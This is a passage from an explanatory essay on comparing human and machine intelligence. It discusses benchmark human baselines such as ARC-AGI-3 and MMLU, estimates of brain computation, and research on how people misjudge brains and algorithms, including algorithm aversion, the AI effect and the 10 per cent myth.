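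With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. So a trained model can now learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from less experience of the game than a typical person needs. But the model had far more experience before it started, and some of that may have been relevant. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for earlier ARC puzzles without being told it, which suggests that its training included such puzzles. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make this kind of preparation harder, but outsiders cannot check what each company's model was trained on.

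### What makes a human baseline fair

The claim "Humans can solve 100 per cent" is also a result of how the foundation set up the test. It tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them had solved completely. If five of the ten solved every game and the other five solved none, the group would score 100 per cent and the average person about 50. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A baseline of 100 per cent overstates how well people do, because it compares one model with the best of a group.

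Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in a 2025 paper on AI evaluation and found that many were too poorly designed or described to support claims about "human-level" performance. They recommend that researchers plan and report whom they test, how they recruit them, and the conditions under which people and machines do the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, covers similar details, including what resources the participants could use.

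By these standards the ARC-AGI-3 study is fairly good. The foundation tested 486 participants in person in San Francisco, giving them 90 minutes for about nine games, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes on each. They received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they solved. The $5 did not depend on how many actions they took, so it was sensible to click around quickly to see what happened, but doing so makes a person look inefficient next to a model in a comparison that counts actions. The participants had no notepad, whereas in one of ARC Prize's extra experiments GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, including a maze solver. ARC Prize cautions that those results measure the model and its tools together.

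Other baselines clearly underestimate people. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics, was for years a standard test of language models. Its creators, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, reported in 2021 that online workers without special training got 34.5 per cent, when guessing gives 25. But nobody expects one person to know 57 subjects, and Hendrycks's group estimated that specialists would get about 90 per cent in their own subjects. A model that got 60 per cent would easily beat the online workers but still score well below the specialists.

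The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence from performance in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A student who knows the answer may still fail an exam because the print is too small. Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar limits before concluding that their abilities differ.

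In an example from his own research, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people pictures that look like television static but that image classifiers sometimes label as an armadillo or a guitar. When people had to guess which label the machine had chosen, they did much better than chance. Researchers had taken the machines' labels as proof that machines see nothing like people do, but the classifier had to choose from a fixed list, while a person is normally free to say that the picture is noise. The experiment removes one apparent difference between machine and human vision, though it does not show that the two are alike, because people still see the static as static.

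The distinction fits ARC-AGI-3 well, because changing the harness revealed some of the competence GPT-6 Astra already had. It is harder to apply to the robots, because nobody has found a small change to the set-up that would let a language model do laundry, but the control software matters there too. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five out of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After researchers improved the controls, it succeeded in all ten and took four minutes, still far longer than the few seconds a person needs.

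### What scores imply about computing power

A person and a machine can reach the same score with very different amounts of computation, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did at chess, so a tie does not show that they have similar computing power. ARC-AGI-3 does not count computation in its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game affect the score, so a model can run for any length of time between moves.

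The cost can vary widely even for one model. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The same model cost $48,090 at medium effort in the standard harness and scored 38.6 per cent. Network size is no better a guide to the score. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, scored 24 per cent with a four-billion-parameter model. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth of that size, reached 35.69 per cent in 2026, though on a public leaderboard instead of the private one.

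People and models also solve the games in different ways. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while they played, then compared what they said in successful games with the written reasoning of language models. People described a rule roughly in half of their games, saying for example that an enemy follows the player without giving its exact timing. Models did this in only 14 per cent of theirs. One model recorded that an object moved down by six pixels, and another listed the coordinates of an enemy's route. People also explored more often without a definite idea to test. Some of these differences may reflect what people bother to say aloud, but the findings do not support the idea that equal scores come from similar processing.

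A success does at least show that the computation used was enough for that task. Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters, uses each of them once per word, and writes 100 words a second:

10¹² × 2 FLOPs × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This is a fifth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered probably enough for everything the brain does. His figure therefore seems higher than necessary for the kinds of writing and problem-solving at which such models equal people. This doesn't show that 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could replace the whole brain, which also keeps a person upright, monitors their surroundings and enables them to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

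We can learn even less from a failure. Nobody knows whether the robots in the laundry test failed because they lacked computing power, suitable data or good software for their hands. The rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent is a reason to be cautious about blaming the hardware, since the better result also cost less.

By the usual rule, training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each word, so a model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training words needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years, a hundred times less. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the two would be equal. A person therefore may not use less computation than the model, but learns from around 100,000 times fewer words. This may be possible partly because a brain does far more processing on each word.

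## How people misjudge brains and machines

Most people judge the brain by what they have seen machines do, what they have read, and how their own thinking feels, rather than by measurements of neural activity. Psychologists have tested some of the resulting errors. Commentators have proposed others, which may be real but are supported by little more than examples.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

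In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and prefer to discuss poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't, though he still considered Kasparov a deep thinker.

Mordecki thinks the public made a similar adjustment after the 1997 match, when chess went from being one of humanity's most admired intellectual activities to just an interesting game. He sees the same pattern in draughts and Go. Writers on AI call this the AI effect: once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence.

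If people stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence whenever a machine acquires it, no result can count against the brain. But Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue showed that chess did not require general intelligence. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) notes that the machine would have needed complete reprogramming to play any other game. Hofstadter's mistake was believing earlier that skill at chess revealed so much about a mind. The AI effect is an error only when people think less of a skill just because a machine has it. Mordecki gives no measurements of opinion before and after the match, so his account doesn't show how often that happens.

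### Traits that people call essentially human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, at Stanford University, listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having beliefs, relationships and a sense of humour. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human.

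People who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher. Santoro and Monin found the same effect in further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all. In one of them, just telling people that AI was improving produced the effect.

The researchers had also expected people to play down the shared traits, but they did not. Participants considered logic just as essential after reading about machines that were good at it. The experiments therefore support only half of the popular account, that people put more weight on what machines lack.

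There is also no correct answer to how essential humour is to being human, so a higher rating is not a mistake about the brain. It could still affect comparisons, because someone who sees love and humour as the core of human nature may care less about how well a machine does at logic. The participants read their articles before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether regular users of such tools still react this way.

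Machines can also make people seem less human or more human, apparently depending on how close to human the machine appears. PsyPost reports experiments in which participants who watched an emotional, dancing robot afterwards saw other people as less human if the robot's abilities were similar to a person's, but as more human if its abilities were superhuman.

### An inflated picture of human thought

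Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging every kind of mind by human performance while exaggerating how good that performance is. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural traditions, which lead people to believe that they reason calmly, know their own motives and depend little on their surroundings.

He took the idea from research on animals. In some comparisons of human and chimpanzee intelligence, the children sat on a familiar carer's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. A sceptic who believes human abilities do not depend on such comforts will overlook this difference.

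His main example from AI is the amount of practice a learner needs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics of AI also point out that people can learn a new category from a single example. Buckner replies that they count human examples too strictly. People need about 10 to 12 images a second to see continuous motion, so at that rate a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets

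10 to 12 images × 600 seconds = 6,000 to 7,200 views

The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Recordings from sleeping rats suggest that they even rehearse maze routes they have never taken. Buckner concludes that ten minutes with the toy, which people would intuitively count as one training example, may amount to tens of thousands.

This correction is fair, but it probably does not remove the brain's advantage. Lee would have had to rehearse every game he ever played about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total. Successive views of a toy are also nearly identical, so thousands of them teach a child much less than thousands of different toys would. People may well underestimate how much experience the brain needs, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody has counted the replays.

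Buckner also distrusts the words "real" and "genuine" in this debate. He cites critics who say that neural networks do not really learn, because real learners can demonstrate what they know from formal definitions, as in a mathematical proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. Critics who redefine "real" learning each time a machine succeeds can always rank machines below people.

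Buckner, a philosopher, supports his diagnosis of anthropofabulation with well-chosen cases, but he did not measure how common it is among AI's critics. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), one philosopher's comments on Buckner's later book, argues that the machines' problems are real and that even ChatGPT-4o struggled with difficulties that had troubled earlier networks. That model is now old, but an unfair comparison can still lead to a correct conclusion. Buckner accepts this, and says he is not trying to prove that networks and people think alike.

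### Distrust after a mistake

There is stronger evidence that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model.

In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. Their task was to predict how well each student had done compared with classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

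The model was clearly more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had watched it beat the human forecaster, although in one study that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

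The participants' confidence helps to explain the result. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among those who got no feedback and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's small errors reduced participants' confidence in it more than seeing their own larger errors reduced their confidence in themselves.

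Dietvorst and his colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion. It makes people overrate human judgement, at least relative to simple statistical formulas, and it cost the participants money. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore reflect a wish for control rather than a belief about accuracy.

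*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports a similar bias against algorithms in language models. In its experiment, every model tested gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, with gaps ranging from about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to about 31 for Llama 3 70B. The models may have learned this bias from human writing.

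### Preference for an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. They measured the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0 per cent, and one who adopts it completely scores 100.

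In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45 per cent of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they were told it came from people. Someone whose first guess was 183 pounds would therefore move to 174 on an algorithm's advice but only to 177 on other people's.

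Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting how popular songs would be and whether one person would find another attractive. The researchers asked 119 academics, mostly recruited through a mailing list for decision research, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics wrongly expected participants to trust the human advice more.

Logg and her colleagues explain that their findings do not conflict with those of Dietvorst's group because their own participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also chose the model at least as often as the human if they had not seen its forecasts, and turned against it only after watching it make mistakes.

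People are also less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgment than over another person's. Logg's group repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the model, but only 66 per cent did when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, which also makes people ignore other people's advice. In another experiment, 70 professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice.

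Even people who prefer algorithms may use them too little. In one test, the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it fully. On average, they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it.

Later researchers have combined many such experiments. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies, conducted by Jackson Lu and his co-authors. They propose that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the decision does not call for personal treatment. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), an analysis of 440 results from 76,142 consumers, found a slight overall aversion to AI, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56 per cent of the time.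 This preference is too small to support claims that people generally fear or worship machines.

### The newest machine of each age

Epstein's point is that people describe the brain as the most advanced machine of their time, and some commentators think this habit makes people underestimate the brain. In the 1630s René Descartes compared the nerves to the water pipes that moved mechanical statues in royal gardens. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz compared them to telegraph wires, and in 1892 the statistician Karl Pearson described the brain as a telephone exchange. In the middle of the twentieth century, people began comparing the brain to a computer. In December 2022 Sam Altman called himself and his readers stochastic parrots, a phrase critics had coined for language models.

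Each of these machines lacks something that brains have. A telephone exchange connects calls but doesn't learn from them, so anyone who took Pearson's comparison literally would overlook the brain's ability to learn. Someone who thinks of a person as a language model may forget that the person also has to keep their balance, digest food and do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

Some such comparisons have been accurate, though. Helmholtz correctly compared nerves to telegraph wires. The same current in a wire can ring a bell or print a message, depending on the device at the end, and nerves from the eye and the ear likewise carry similar signals to different parts of the brain. Physiologists also correctly describe the heart as a pump. Nor do the comparisons consistently underrate the brain, since a computer can do far more than a telephone exchange. They show that people borrow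 ideas from the technology around them, but whether the computer is a good comparison depends on the evidence about brains.

### Computing power and fluent text

Another common mistake is to treat processing speed as a measure of intelligence. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy over time, with lines marking the level of an insect's brain, a mouse's, a human's and all human brains combined. A reader could easily conclude that a computer above the mouse line is as intelligent as a mouse, but Kurzweil himself expected the software to arrive later than the hardware. The simulations of *C. elegans* also show that enough processing power does not guarantee a working model.

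The size of a simulation can mislead in the same way. In 2009, IBM announced a simulation with about 1.6 billion neurons and nearly nine trillion synapses, and said it exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. News reports described it as a simulated cat brain. Henry Markram, whose own models were much more detailed, called the announcement a public relations stunt. He was a competitor, but he was right that matching a cat's neuron count does not reproduce its abilities.

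Fluent text is a more recent source of confusion. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a test in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, 23 per cent of the time. ELIZA understands nothing, so its result is clear evidence that people can mistake simple text processing for a mind. GPT-4.5's result is harder to interpret because researchers disagree about whether such models understand anything.

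The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks chatbots are no more than mirrors. In an interview with Nautilus, she compared their output to a face in a bathroom mirror, which has no warmth or depth of its own. She blames a century of science fiction for teaching people to expect a machine mind. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) also thinks scientists who talk about "thinking machines" draw on their audience's familiarity with such stories.

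These diagnoses don't include a test of how much science fiction affects anyone's judgement. The mirror is also a poor comparison for some of what models do. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person needed, which is hard to describe as reflecting text that people had written. Someone who describes every success as a reflection may underestimate the machine.

### The 10 per cent myth

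Many people believe the myth that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. In a 2012 study by Sanne Dekker and colleagues, 48 per cent of teachers in the United Kingdom and 46 per cent in the Netherlands agreed with it. In a 2013 survey for the Michael J. Fox Foundation, 65 per cent of Americans did. In 2017 Kelly Macdonald and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the members of the American public they questioned believed it, as did 14 per cent of people who had taken many courses related to neuroscience. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the lower figure in 2017 does not prove that the belief was becoming less common.

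The psychologist William James wrote in 1907 that people use only a small part of their possible mental resources. In 1936 the journalist Lowell Thomas added a figure in his introduction to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, attributing to James the idea that the average person develops only a tenth of their latent mental ability. People later took this claim about undeveloped ability to mean that most of the brain's tissue goes unused.

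The claim that nine tenths of brain tissue does nothing is false. Brain scans show activity throughout the brain, even during sleep, and damage to almost any region can impair some ability. The brain also uses a fifth of the body's energy, which would be very wasteful if most of it did nothing.

Lennie's energy calculation implied that perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of the cortex's neurons can be highly active at once. But different neurons are active at different moments, so the whole cortex still gets used, just as a typist uses the whole keyboard while pressing only a key or two at a time. Making all the neurons fire together would cause something like a seizure.

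People who believe the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains will underestimate how much brain tissue ordinary speech and vision take. They will also overestimate the brain's potential, because they think it has a large unused reserve, and they may expect people to overtake machines one day by using that reserve.

### From the claim to the headline

In June 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing a laboratory to pursue "superintelligence". The newspaper announced the story on social media as breaking news and described the laboratory's goal as a hypothetical system that "exceeds the powers of the human brain".

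Burnett (2025), a neuroscientist, criticised the post phrase by phrase in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*. He complained that it was a rumour about preparations to announce an effort to build something that did not exist. He then criticised the idea of an AI "more powerful" than the brain, his own wording for the newspaper's phrase. In physics, power is the rate of energy use. Any large AI system already uses energy faster than the brain, so being more powerful in that sense is no achievement.

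Burnett was right that "powers" could mean almost anything in the post. But the word "hypothetical" was fair warning, and Meta did announce the laboratory by the end of the month. He went too far in calling the comparison meaningless, because a company could say which tasks its system should do better than people, and independent testers could check. The post would have been clearer if it had described a system meant to outperform people at most intellectual work.

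The second case is an exaggeration in the brain's favour. In July 2026, when PNAS published Aizenbud and colleagues' comparison of human and rat neurons, SciTechDaily reported that single human neurons may be "far more powerful computing units than previously understood". But the researchers had measured how badly one fixed type of artificial network predicted each cell's spikes.

The claim changed as it reached the public. The team gave every cell a network of the same size and compared human neurons only with those of rats, but SciTechDaily reported that imitating human neurons took more complex networks than imitating those of "other mammals". The article also linked the finding to language, mathematics and imagination, although the study modelled separate cells receiving artificial input. Some of the exaggeration came from Segev, one of the study's leaders, who told journalists that a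 single neuron was "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device".

The largest change was from "hard to predict" to "powerful". Imagine a cell that fired completely at random. A network could do no better than guess, so its AUC would be 0.5 and its complexity index would be

log₁₀(1000 × 0.5) / 2 ≈ 1.35

The random cell's index is more than three times the average for the human neurons, yet the cell would compute nothing useful. The human cells in the study were not random, but the example shows that the index alone cannot establish computing power.

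The columnist in ITPro repeated an estimate that one brain could hold roughly all the data the world generates in a year. The market research company IDC put the data created and copied in 2020 at about 64 zettabytes (6.4 × 10²² bytes). Based on measurements by Bartol's group, the brain's synapses could hold up to about 600 terabytes (6 × 10¹⁴ bytes), so the estimate is about 100 million times too high.

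### What the public and experts believe

Before their main experiments, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each of the 20 traits. They rated humans higher on every trait, including doing computations and remembering things, though the gap was small for the traits shared with AI. But even a cheap calculator was already faster and more reliable than any person at arithmetic. Unless the participants took "computations" to mean something much broader than arithmetic, they overestimated the brain on this task.

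People sometimes rate AI above humans. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about hiring in December 2022, 47 per cent thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15 per cent thought it would be worse. But 44 per cent thought AI would be worse at seeing the potential of someone who did not quite fit the job description. These answers fit the MIT account, in which people trust machines with uniform decisions but prefer humans where individual treatment matters.

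Experts have mostly answered the separate question of when machines will overtake people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Researchers in 2023 therefore still thought people were ahead at some tasks, but they expected that lead to end much sooner than respondents had the year before.

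The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace's team asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Either the researchers understood the two questions differently, or they had no settled opinion about how human and machine abilities compare.
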